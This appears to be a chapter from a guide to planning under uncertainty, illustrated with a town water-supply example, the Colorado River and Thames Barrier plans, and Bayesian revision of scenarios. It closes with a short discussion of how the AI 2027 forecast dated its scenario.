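So far the council has considered a fixed set of options and three futures. Robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, uses a computer to test plans in many more futures and then improve them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a plan and look for what would make it fail, whereas in an ordinary analysis they first seek agreement about the future and then rank the options. The engineer could do a small version on a spreadsheet.

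1. **Propose a plan and define success.** The engineer proposes the reserved site and counts a total cost of 200 or less as success.
2. **Run the plan through many futures.** The engineer combines 13 levels of demand, from 80 to 200 units in steps of 10, with six prices for the later expansion, from 1.0 to 2.0 per unit in steps of 0.2. In each of these 78 futures the town expands only if that is cheaper than bringing in tankers. The plan succeeds in 46.
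3. **Find the conditions in which it fails.** All but one of the 24 futures with demand of 170 or more are failures. So are all nine futures in which demand is between 140 and 160 and expansion costs at least 1.6 per unit.
4. **Revise the plan and test it again.** Suppose a builder will guarantee an expansion price of 1.2 in return for 3 today. The cost is then at most 180 for any demand up to 160, and the plan succeeds in 54 futures. It now fails only when demand reaches 170 or more.

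The council now only needs to decide whether demand above 160 is credible, and the size of the factory's water main suggests that it isn't. If someone shows that a second main is possible, the engineer can go back to the fourth step and try a larger site.

With two drivers, the pattern of failures is easy to see on a chart. Real studies may have thirty drivers, so analysts use algorithms to search the results for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. This search is called scenario discovery. Planners usually start by imagining a bad future, but here they find the pessimistic case by looking for what breaks the plan.

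### The Colorado River

The largest official use of the method is a study of the Colorado River, published in 2012. The river supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation, the US government agency that runs the river's two big dams, worked with RAND to test the existing rules for running the river in 23,508 futures. Each future combined a set of river flows with one of six paths for water demand and one of two ways of operating the reservoirs behind the dams, Lake Powell and, further downstream, Lake Mead.

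One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead at least 1,000 feet above sea level. The analysts found that the rules were likely to fail if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million a year during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) In the warmer climates they considered, rain and snow would have to be at least 5 per cent above the historical average to avoid this. Specific thresholds like these are far more useful to a water manager than a general warning that the future may be dry.

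The study tested four packages of measures, including desalination, water recycling and conservation. When flows declined, the two packages that kept Lake Mead highest cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. In follow-up work in 2015, Evan Bloom compared plans by regret, which was high for carrying on as before in dry futures and for building everything in wet ones. As with the town's reserved site, plans that added supplies only as conditions worsened did reasonably well in both, but none was best in every future.

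The Bureau of Reclamation used the approach again when it had to replace operating rules that expire in 2026. Its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) compares six sets of rules in 400 futures. The largest yearly cut in deliveries below Lake Mead ranges from 0.6 million acre-feet under one set to 4.0 million under another, out of a normal total of 9 million. Most of the thresholds are physical. For example, the Bureau measures the share of months in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, because the dam can't generate electricity below 3,490.

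The Bureau of Reclamation doesn't rely on odds because, it says, the probabilistic projections in its earlier planning didn't convey the real risks and contributed to too little protection against the drought. More than twenty years of research had improved its forecasts only slightly, and the Bureau adds that scientists don't agree on how to assign probabilities to future flows.

According to these results, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs if the river becomes critically dry, averaging less than 10 million acre-feet a year. The Bureau's preferred plan is a ten-year framework within which it would rewrite the detailed rules roughly every two years. This flexibility suits the method, but the Bureau chose it largely because the seven US states that share the river hadn't agreed on anything longer after four years of talks. Advocates of robust decision making hope that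 people can agree on a plan without agreeing about the future. On the Colorado, the states also have to agree on who gives up water, which testing more futures can't settle.

### Hidden weights

Critics of these methods argue that planners who refuse to state probabilities still imply them by choosing which futures to test. Anderson and Zachary argue that the worst-case and regret rules often replace arbitrary odds with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Using hundreds of futures makes each one less important, but the result still depends on the mix. The engineer's first plan succeeded in 46 of 78 futures, or 59 per cent. If the engineer had tested demand only up to 160 units instead of 200, the same plan would have succeeded in 45 of 54, or 83 per cent.

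The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) makes it possible to see such choices in a real study. Its 400 futures came from five sources:

| Source of the river flows | Futures |
|---|---|
| Flows recorded from 1988 to 2023, in their historical order from different starting years | 36 |
| Climate models | 64 |
| Recorded flows with a drying trend and larger swings | 100 |
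| Reshuffled flows from a drought in the late 16th century | 50 |
| Older climate models, with wet and dry spells in patterns from the distant past | 150 |

For the last two sources, staff used an algorithm that picks each new future to be as different as possible from those already in the set. This fills gaps well but includes more unusual futures than their likelihood justifies. Staff first removed 996 very wet candidates from the 5,600 in the last group, because they doubted the high flows and didn't want to make the set wetter. Half of the climate-model futures in the second row use RCP8.5. In the final set, about half the futures are drier than the average since 1988, and about a tenth average less than 11 million acre-feet a year.

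Each of these decisions is defensible, but together they partly act as probabilities by influencing the results. A plan that protects Lake Powell in 70 per cent of the futures doesn't necessarily have a 70 per cent chance of protecting it. Others thought the draft was too optimistic. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports complaints that its flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change and that some of the proposed cuts were too small.

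The Bureau's best answer to this objection is to report the results separately for different conditions. It sorts the futures into four groups by average flow over the next ten years, from 12–13 million acre-feet, which is close to the recent average, down to less than 10 million. A reader who expects 11.5 million can look at the group that includes that flow and ignore how many futures the others contain. This resolves most of the problem, although the futures within a group can still be unrepresentative in other ways, such as how long their droughts last. A planner can also repeat the count with a different mixture of futures and see whether the ranking of the plans changes.

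### Cost and dependence on the model

The method can also be expensive, because somebody has to build the model first. Practitioners admit that many organisations cannot afford a full analysis. The Bureau already had a model of the river, and it ran a trial before using the method in its main study, which is a sensible way to limit the expense. A small town can do what the engineer did and vary two or three drivers on a spreadsheet. That will miss some combinations, but it is a better test than three cases alone.

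A more serious criticism is that every run uses the same model. If the model leaves something out, all 400 futures will leave it out too, and the large number may give readers false confidence. Advocates reply that the model needs only to show which assumptions matter to the choice, so it can be useful without predicting accurately. They also vary uncertain relationships inside the model, not just its inputs. This helps with relationships that somebody has thought to question, but not with the others.

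The town's ranking, for instance, depends on a shortage cost of 3 per unit. If the true figure were 6, the reserved site would look even better, because it avoids shortages in all three cases. If it were 1.5, the plain 100-unit plant would cost 122.5 on average and the reserved site 123, so the council would have no financial reason to pay for the site.

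## Choosing signposts and triggers

The reserved site costs the town 123 on average only if the council always expands in time and never by mistake, which no real council can count on. To get even part of the saving, the council has to decide today what it will watch and what reading would make it build. A signpost is an observable indicator that planners choose in advance because it helps tell the scenarios apart. A trigger is the signpost reading, or the probability, at which they take an action they have already prepared.

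### Listing what the plan depends on

One way to find signposts is to ask what would have to go wrong for the plan to fail. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army. The army had been planning up to thirty years ahead by extending current trends, which are a poor guide when the future is very uncertain. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

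1. **List the important assumptions.** An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change its plan significantly should it prove false.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** Planners look for plausible events within the planning period that would break each assumption.
3. **Choose signposts.** These are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening.
4. **Choose shaping actions.** These make it more likely that the assumption turns out as the planners want.
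5. **Choose hedging actions.** These prepare the organisation for the assumption's failure.

Planners can take the last three steps in any order. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates them with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The dinner depends on fine weather, and a morning forecast of rain is the signpost. It also depends on an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is a hedging action.

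The town's plan is to build 100 units and reserve the site. The engineer might list these assumptions:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large factory opens | An application for planning permission | Charge large new users for the capacity they need | Reserve the site |
| Expansion will cost about 1.2 per unit | Bids for similar work nearby | Pay a builder to guarantee the price | Agree terms for buying water from the neighbour |
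| Households go on using as much water as they do now | Meter readings, compared with the number of homes | Offer rebates for water-saving taps | Keep a contract for tankers |

Listing the assumptions is useful in itself, because the ones that do the most damage are often those nobody has stated. Dewar says that a typical application uncovers one or two of these. In late 2000 he and his colleagues told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economy would keep booming, which surprised the head of planning. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

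Evidence that the method improves results is weak. Dewar admits that nobody can easily count the surprises it has prevented. Judging a planning method by whether planners find it useful, as the 1993 report proposes, isn't enough, because the business students who rated their scenarios highly forecast worse with them. Still, the method takes little effort, and a planner who has to name a signpost for every vulnerable assumption will at least notice when an assumption has none.

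### Mapping what can follow what

A list of assumptions doesn't show how long each measure will last or what the council could do next. Planners can work out both with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method with roots in Dutch water management. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) recommends forming a strategic vision, committing to short-term actions and setting up a framework to guide later ones.

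The method relies on finding the point at which changing conditions stop a measure from achieving its objective. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) calls this an adaptation tipping point. The council would first state its objective, such as supplying the town without tankers. It would then list the possible measures and find the level of demand at which each stops being enough. Finally, it would work out when demand would reach those levels, which depends on how fast it grows from today's 90 units.

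| Measure | Enough until demand reaches | Years left if demand grows by 1 unit a year | Years left if it grows by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-unit plant | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| The same plant, with leak repairs and water-saving taps | 110 | 20 | 10 |
| Plant expanded to 160 units | 160 | 70 | 35 |

Next, the council arranges the measures into sequences, or pathways. Planners often draw these like a metro map, in which each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point and stations mark where the council can switch to another line. The map shows dead ends. If the council sells the reserved site for housing, the line to 160 units disappears, and a town that outgrows its repaired pipes will have to buy water from its neighbour. The council then chooses what to do first, which later options to keep open, and which signal will trigger a switch. It then monitors the signals and redraws the map when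 something changes.

The signal has to come at least one lead time before the tipping point. If an expansion takes three years and demand is growing by 2 units a year, the council must start when demand reaches 94 to finish by the time it reaches 100. If demand is growing by 1 unit a year, the council can wait until 97.

A map like this is easier to agree on than a forecast, because people who expect different growth can still accept that the plant is full at 100 units. The map becomes unwieldy as the number of measures grows. Five measures can be put in 120 orders, most of which planners have to discard by judgement. Tipping points are also less clear when the objective is a matter of taste, such as how many weeks of hosepipe bans are tolerable.

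### What makes a good signpost

A signpost is useful only if it is more likely to appear in some scenarios than in others. Suppose the engineer looks at comparable towns and finds that building permits surged early in 80 per cent of those where demand later became high, 30 per cent of those where it was central and 10 per cent of those where it was low. A surge is then good evidence of high demand. A hot summer isn't, even if councillors are concerned about it, because it is about equally likely in all three cases.

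The reading also has to arrive before the lead time runs out. The town's water meters measure demand almost perfectly, but they will show 160 units only when the tankers are already in use. A council that waited for that reading would pay 105 for the plant and site and another 180 whenever demand was high, which comes to 150 on average. It would do better not to reserve the site, which would save 5. Permits are less accurate than meters, but they are issued before the houses are built and start using water.

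Finally, a good signpost is hard to misread. Dewar and colleagues want indications that are unambiguous and that nobody has planted to mislead. The second condition matters to towns as well as to armies. A food company might apply for permission in three towns to get better terms from the one it prefers. Builders might rush to file permits before a new tax takes effect. The council can guard against some of this by defining a surge exactly, for example as permits for 50 per cent more homes than the average of the previous five years, and by naming the register it will count from. It could also require two such years in a row, which would make the signal more certain but give the council a year's less warning.

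### False alarms and misses

Expanding the plant costs 72, and a shortage costs 180. If *p* is the chance of high demand, expansion is worthwhile when

180*p* > 72, or *p* > 0.40

so the trigger is a 40 per cent chance of high demand. The same figure comes from comparing the two possible mistakes. A false alarm, in which the town expands and doesn't need to, wastes 72. A miss, in which it doesn't expand and needed to, costs 108 more than expanding would have. The trigger is 72 / (72 + 108). If a miss were much worse than that, the council should act on a much smaller chance.

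At the engineer's starting figure of 25 per cent, the council should wait. A surge in permits raises the chance of high demand to about 53 per cent, and the absence of a surge lowers it to 8 per cent. The council should therefore expand after a surge and otherwise leave the plant alone. Across all three cases, a surge appears 37.5 per cent of the time, and high demand arrives without one 5 per cent of the time, so the average cost is

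105 + 0.375 × 72 + 0.05 × 180 = 141

That is only 4 less than the 145 for a plain plant of 100 units, whereas perfect foresight would save 22. Reserving the site but ignoring the permits would cost 150, so the signal is worth 9, and the town pays 5 of that to reserve the site. If the reservation cost 10, the council shouldn't buy it. Flexibility is worth only as much as the signal used to decide when to exercise it, so planners who assume they will always use an option correctly will pay too much for it.

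The council can make the trigger looser or stricter by changing what counts as a surge. The middle row of this table shows the rule used so far, and the other two rows use similar invented figures.

| Rise in permits that triggers expansion | Chance of seeing it if demand will be high / central / low | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% / 60% / 30% | 37.5% | 1.3% | 151 |
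| 50% | 80% / 30% / 10% | 17.5% | 5.0% | 141 |
| 100% | 50% / 15% / 5% | 8.8% | 12.5% | 143 |

The loosest rule almost never misses high demand, but it is worse than never expanding. A 25 per cent rise is so common that seeing one raises the chance of high demand to only 39 per cent, just below the trigger. The strictest rule costs slightly more than the middle one because a miss costs more than a false alarm.

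These results depend on how accurately the engineer knows the signal's reliability. If the 80 per cent came from five fast-growing towns, four of which had a surge, one fewer surge would have made it 60 per cent. The average cost would then be 146, and the site would no longer be worth reserving. Few planners have enough past cases to rule out an error of that size.

The decision to act on the surge depends much less on the estimated odds. Once the town has the site, expanding after a surge and not otherwise is the right rule for any starting chance of high demand between about 16 and 72 per cent, assuming central demand stays twice as likely as low demand. Councillors whose estimates differ widely within that range can therefore still agree on the signpost. Buying the site in the first place requires more agreement, because it pays only if the starting chance is above about 21 per cent.

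The council could also act in stages, paying for the design and planning permission when the first permits come in and signing the building contract only if the rise continues. Early preparation shortens the lead time if the building is needed and costs little if the first permits were a false alarm.

### London's flood defences

The 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan applies these ideas to the tidal flood defences of London and the land downstream. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, reports that the defences protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion worth of homes. The agency runs the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Upstream of the barrier, walls hold back ordinary high tides, and the agency closes the gates when a higher tide would overtop these walls. Downstream, taller walls have to hold back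 storm tides without the barrier.

Rising seas will eventually make storm tides too high for the barrier and the downstream walls. Before that, the agency will have to close the barrier too often to maintain the gates properly. It has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Raising the upstream walls reduces closures because the agency can leave the barrier open during more high tides.

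The pathways divide when the barrier is no longer enough. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including upgrading the present barrier, adding areas of marsh to store floodwater, and building a new barrier at one of two sites downstream. Four options are nearly equal in costs and benefits. The other three add a second set of gates and locks for ships and are too expensive to justify now, although the agency expects to need one of them by 2120 whatever it chooses first. Until it decides, it has to secure land for every option, as in the example of the town's reserved site but on a much larger scale. The two areas where a new barrier might go cover 4 and 7 square kilometres.

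As on the town's metro map, the physical thresholds are fixed but the dates can change. The plan sets the height of the walls at each stage. The Environment Agency brings the deadlines forward if the projected rise in sea level speeds up, and can push them back if it slows. If the projected rise increased a lot, the agency might consider a different pathway. It checks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and barrier closures. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the agency does this every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

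Some of these indicators are better signposts than others. Sea level is easy to measure. The gauge at Southend recorded an average rise of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The review notes that the current rate is similar to the highest official scenario, which the agency uses to set its dates. But that scenario assumes a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, an average of more than 10 millimetres a year. At the measured rate, the sea had risen only about a tenth of a metre of that by 2018. As the agency itself warns, the agreement so far is little guide to the rest of the century.

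River flows are even harder to interpret. Flows had increased over thirty years in 93 per cent of the series the agency analysed, but the agency couldn't tell whether the cause was a lasting change or natural variation.

The number of barrier closures is the easiest indicator to misread. An exceptionally wet winter led to 50 closures in the closure year that ended in mid-2014. The limit of 50 a year is an average, so a single year can't breach it. Yet Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that the barrier had breached the limit for the first time, and London's mayor called for a review. Only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures, and the agency found no statistically significant increase over the whole period.

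Even so, the agency brought several dates forward in 2023. The table combines the review's list of original deadlines, the current deadlines and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Task | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
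| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The agency moved the upstream date by fifteen years on the basis of a simulation rather than a count of past closures. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a Monte Carlo model of how often the barrier will have to close, given sea level, storm surges, tidal cycles and the accuracy of forecasts. Using the model was sensible, because waiting for the yearly counts to show a clear trend might have left too little time to raise the walls. But the trigger now depends on the model's assumptions, including that by 2040 the agency will forecast every high tide to within 0.2 metres.

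Forecast accuracy matters because the agency also risks false alarms and misses. When it isn't sure whether a tide will reach the threshold, it closes the barrier as a precaution. It is right to act on a small chance, because a miss could flood part of London, while a false alarm means one unnecessary closure. But every unnecessary closure counts towards the 50, so if the forecasts don't improve enough, the agency may have to raise the upstream walls earlier still.

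The agency moved the choice of barrier from 2050 to 2040 for a different reason. It decided that it had to allow more time for planning and approval, although the year in which London needs the barrier hadn't changed.

That may still not be enough. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials at the agency thought the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because they were using it more than expected and it was wearing out faster. According to Rosanes's summary in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, the report put the cost at £20 billion or more and the building time at up to 30 years. If building takes 30 years, the decision is due by 2030 for a barrier needed by 2060, and was due in 2020 for one needed by 2050. A decision in 2040 would leave only 10 to 20 years to build it.

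These are officials' views in a newspaper, not a revised plan, and 30 years is the upper end of their estimate. But the history of the present barrier makes a long lead time believable. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), pressure for a barrier began after the flood of 1953, the government settled on the site in the late 1960s and work began in 1974. The barrier came into operation in 1982, almost 30 years after the flood.

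### How triggers fail

The Thames plan has had more attention than most, and its difficulties are probably common elsewhere. One is that nobody in particular has to act. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length, and the rest belong to other organisations and landowners. In London, an act of 1879 lets the agency do neglected work itself and recover the cost, but outside the area the act covers, it has no express power to force an owner to do maintenance. By 2023 its partners were asking for clearer roles. The agency now names who must do each task and by when. For example, councils have until 2030 to develop plans for their riversides, and owners upstream of the barrier have until 2050 to adapt or raise their walls. Those named may still lack the money or willingness to act. According to Rosanes, some people in the agency doubt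 that the upstream work is feasible, because it needs the cooperation of so many landowners.

The town's planning office counts the permits, but the waterworks needs the count and could miss a surge for years unless somebody has the job of passing it on. Schoemaker and Phadnis likewise argue that scenario planning seldom helps an organisation respond in time unless the organisation also monitors outside change and has strategies it can adapt. The council should write down who checks the signpost, how often, whom they tell and which budget the 72 will come from.

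Planners also set triggers too late, usually because they underestimate the lead time. In its 2012 plan, the agency allowed 5 years for planning the work on the downstream walls, but it now allows 10 to 15. To meet the 2040 deadline, planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030, rather than in 2035 as the original allowance implied. Lead times, like costs, are best estimated from a reference class of similar projects. The mean or a high percentile is safer than the median because delays have long tails.

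A trigger can also fail, even with an owner and a sensible date, because people explain away the reading when it arrives, often for a respectable reason. The 50 closures of 2013–14 came from one very wet winter, and anyone who discounted them for that reason was right. But the first bad year of a real trend will also have some special cause, and by the time a ten-year average confirms the trend, much of the lead time will be gone. Similarly, the barrier's original design life ended in 2030, but the agency later judged that the barrier could last until 2070. An extension like that may reflect careful inspection or a reluctance to spend billions, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

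The council can make this harder by recording in advance which excuses it will accept, such as a change in the tax on new homes. It can also make expansion the default once permits pass the trigger, so that councillors who want to wait must vote for a delay and record their reasons in the minutes. Someone whose budget would suffer shouldn't judge the reading, given how readily the students dismissed pessimistic scenarios about their own work.

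False alarms make the next warning easier to dismiss, so the council should know beforehand how many to expect. On the engineer's figures, 47 per cent of surges are followed by low or central demand. The engineer should explain before building starts that unused new capacity wouldn't necessarily mean the signpost had failed.

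## Revising the probabilities and redrawing the cases

When building permits surge, the engineer raises the chance of high demand from 25 to 53 per cent. The engineer calculates the new figure with Bayes' rule, which gives the right adjustment to probabilities when news arrives. The rule assumes that one of the existing cases is at least roughly right. If none is, the planner has to write new cases.

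### Bayes' rule across three cases

To apply the rule, the engineer multiplies each case's old probability by the chance of seeing the news if that case is true. The engineer then divides each product by the sum of all three, so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

| Case | Old probability | Chance of a surge | Product | After a surge | After no surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (80) | 25% | 10% | 2.5% | 7% | 36% |
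| Central (100) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 40% | 56% |
| High (160) | 25% | 80% | 20% | 53% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | – | 37.5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column repeats the calculation with the chances of seeing no surge, which are 90, 70 and 20 per cent.

Only the ratios between the chances matter. A surge is eight times as likely in the high case as in the low one, so observing one moves the odds between those two cases from even to 8 to 1. The shift would be the same if the chances were 8 and 1 per cent instead of 80 and 10.

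The 80 per cent figure is the chance of a surge if demand is high, not the chance that demand is high given a surge, which is what the council wants to know. A surge is less likely under central demand, but central demand was twice as likely as high demand to begin with, so it still has a 40 per cent chance of being the true case after a surge.

### The average revision is zero

Before the permit figures come out, the engineer knows that the chance of high demand will go to either 53 or 8 per cent. The first has a 37.5 per cent chance of happening and the second 62.5 per cent, so on average the new figure will be

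0.375 × 53.3 + 0.625 × 8 = 25

which is the old one. Mean demand behaves the same way. It will go from 110 units to about 131 or about 98, and the average of those, weighted by their chances, is 110. This has to be so. An engineer who expected next year's figure to be higher on average would already have a reason to raise this year's.

Rises and falls needn't be equally common. Here a fall is more likely but smaller. A forecaster watching for a rare event should expect many small downward revisions and an occasional large upward one. A run of large revisions in one direction is more suspicious, because it suggests that the forecaster used only part of the news each time. The river forecasts before the Grand Forks flood also rose step by step, but a single run proves little, since bad news can arrive several days in a row. Even if rises and falls are equally likely, four revisions will all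 go the same way one time in eight.

Planners can also check whether they revise too much. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that, if someone updates correctly, the squares of all the revisions from the first forecast until the outcome is known should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first probability. For the engineer's 25 per cent, that is about 0.19. Going up to 53 per cent and back down to 25 adds 0.16 to the sum. An engineer who often goes up and back like this several times before a question is settled is reacting to noise.

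### Counting the same news twice

Suppose the local newspaper reports the surge, and a month later a consultant's report mentions rapid growth in construction, but both took their figures from the same planning register. The second report adds no new evidence, so the chance of high demand is still 53 per cent. If the engineer treats the two reports as independent and applies the rule twice, the figure wrongly rises to 77 per cent.

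With a trigger of 40 per cent, the mistake does no harm, because 53 per cent is already enough to justify building. If the expansion cost 120 instead of 72, the trigger would be 67 per cent, and the repeated number would lead the council to build when it should not.

The remedy is to estimate how likely the second report is in each case, given the first. A consultant who copies the register will report growth whatever the demand, so the report is equally likely in all three cases and the probabilities do not change. Most second reports are only partly independent of the first. Suppose school enrolment also rises, and that among towns with a permit surge, enrolment rose in 90 per cent of those with high demand, 70 per cent of those with central demand and 60 per cent of those with low demand. The probability of high demand then rises from 53 to 60 per cent, well short of 77.

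Double counting is harder to notice when the reports are people's opinions. Three councillors who separately tell the engineer that the town is booming may all have got the idea from the same newspaper.

### How people revise in practice

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of a thousand poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with the numbers reversed. Somebody picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, replacing each one, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mainly red bag at 70 to 80 per cent, whereas Bayes' rule gives 97 per cent. Edwards called this tendency to revise too little "conservatism", but other researchers kept finding people who revised their estimates too much.

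Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, reconcile much of this. They showed people a card from one of two decks and asked which deck it came from. People changed their minds too much when the decks were nearly alike, which made the card weak evidence, and too little when the decks were very different. The researchers found the same pattern in sports betting and financial markets, where mistakes cost money, which makes it more convincing than a laboratory result alone. They suggest that people know which way to revise their beliefs but not how far, so they settle on a moderate change. If the town's councillors do the same, they will overreact to a dry summer and underreact to a surge in permits.

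Atanasov and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. The least skilled tended to repeat their first forecast or to make rare, large changes. This is partly because a good first forecast needs less correction, so a poor forecaster won't improve just by making smaller revisions.

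Small steps also have to be frequent. The engineer who closed a fifth of the gap to 160 units once a year was still far behind after three years. Closing a fifth of the remaining gap every month would have raised the forecast from 100 to about 156 within a year.

Economists test professional forecasts by checking whether one revision predicts the next, as the Bank of England did with its own forecasts, or whether a revision predicts the forecast error. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) ran the second test on the average inflation forecast in a long-running American survey. When the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, inflation typically came in about 1.2 points above the new forecast, so the forecasters as a group had made less than half the revision needed.

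Pedro Bordalo and colleagues (2020) looked at individual forecasters and found that, for most of the economic series they tested, someone who had just raised a forecast had usually raised it too far. The average forecast can still move too little, because each forecaster sees only some of the news and may overreact to that part. A planner who averages several experts should therefore suspect that the average hasn't moved enough, while a planner with one expert should suspect that the forecast has moved too far. It is unclear how well this carries over from inflation to water demand.

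The engineer can avoid some of these errors by writing down the 10, 30 and 80 per cent before the permit figures come out. Anyone who chooses these chances afterwards will be tempted to pick ones that lead to the answer they already favour.

### When new probabilities aren't enough

Bayes' rule divides 100 per cent of the probability among the existing cases, so one of them will still come out as the most probable even if all are wrong.

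Suppose permits rise to eight times their normal level. The engineer would have given this a 1 per cent chance in the high case, 0.1 per cent in the central case and 0.01 per cent in the low case. The rule now puts high demand at 83 per cent, but that is because the other two cases fit the reading even worse. A planner can see that all three fit badly by checking the total of the products, which is the overall chance of the reading. It is 0.3 per cent here, compared with 37.5 per cent for an ordinary surge.

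It helps to keep a spare case for "something else". If the engineer had given it a probability of 5 per cent and guessed that it had a 20 per cent chance of producing such a reading, its probability would now be 78 per cent. The guess is crude, but almost any reasonable guess would lead to the same conclusion. A case given a probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens. Some improbable readings, however, are due to chance. A council that watches twenty signposts should expect one of them each year to show a reading that had a one in twenty chance.

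A new driver is another reason to redraw the cases. Suppose the neighbouring town's wells become contaminated and the town asks to buy 50 units a year. None of the three cases included this demand, so changing their probabilities can't account for it.

Finally, the central case can reach or pass one of the old outer cases. This has partly happened after an ordinary surge, when high demand becomes the most likely of the three cases and the engineer has no case worse than what the town mainly expects. Climate scientists had the reverse problem when the emissions in RCP8.5 became implausible, because the top of their range no longer described a plausible future.

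### Redrawing the cases

A new set of cases is most useful when readers can compare it with the old one. That takes some discipline from the planner:

1. **Score the old edition first.** Compare what it predicted with what has happened so far, before anyone has a new story to defend.
2. **Date the new edition and keep the definitions.** If the old central case was the median, give the new median, even if the planner now prefers another measure.
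3. **State what changed and why.** Separate new facts from new methods and from changes of mind.
4. **Keep the old edition where readers can find it.** Without it nobody can see a run of revisions in the same direction.
5. **Start from a blank page at intervals.** Rebuild the outer cases as well as the central one, without looking at the previous set.

The town's record might look like this:

| Edition | Cases (units) | Probabilities | What changed |
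|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | 80, 100, 160 | 25%, 50%, 25% | First edition |
| March, year 2 | 80, 100, 160 | 7%, 40%, 53% | Permits surged |
| October, year 2 | 130, 150, 210 | 7%, 40%, 53% | The town agreed to sell its neighbour 50 units |

The second edition changes only the probabilities of the cases, while the third redraws the cases themselves. A planner who redraws the cases also has to recalculate the triggers. Expanding the plant costs 72 and now prevents a shortage that would cost at least 90 even in the lowest case, so the council should expand the plant regardless of what the permits show. However, expanding onto the reserved site brings the plant to only 160 units, which is short of the 210 in the new high case.

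Each time the cases are redrawn, readers have to learn a new set, and a planner who redraws every few months can always claim that the latest set fits the facts. It is better to keep the existing cases and revise only their probabilities until the cases fail one of the tests above.

### AI 2027 and the year in its title

Few scenarios have as public a revision history as *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop. They belong to, or helped, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving the AI company OpenAI. In the story, published on 3 April 2025, AI agents become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, follows by early 2028, and the story then splits into two endings. The group scrapped its first full draft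 and wrote the story again.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave dates for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their most likely year was 2027, and their medians were later.

| Forecaster | Median | 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
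| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch (three professional forecasters) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Kokotajlo's own median was early 2028. These distributions have a long tail on the late side, like the durations of the town's pipe-laying jobs, so the most likely year comes well before the median.

Scott Alexander, one of the authors, told his blog readers that they might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also explains that the date was kept because 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely and because changing it would be annoying. Readers who saw only the title would not know this. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027*, a post and discussion from the same month, found the choice very odd because, by the authors' own figures, events would probably discredit the warning just before people needed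 it. Lifland replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the project began and that each author gave at least a 20 per cent chance to a superhuman coder by then, but conceded that perhaps they should have lengthened the story.

The date was only one of many details in the story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs develop, and said that any specific goal would have been unlikely. As with the factory that opens in the town's fourth year, the full story had a tiny probability even if the general direction was likely.

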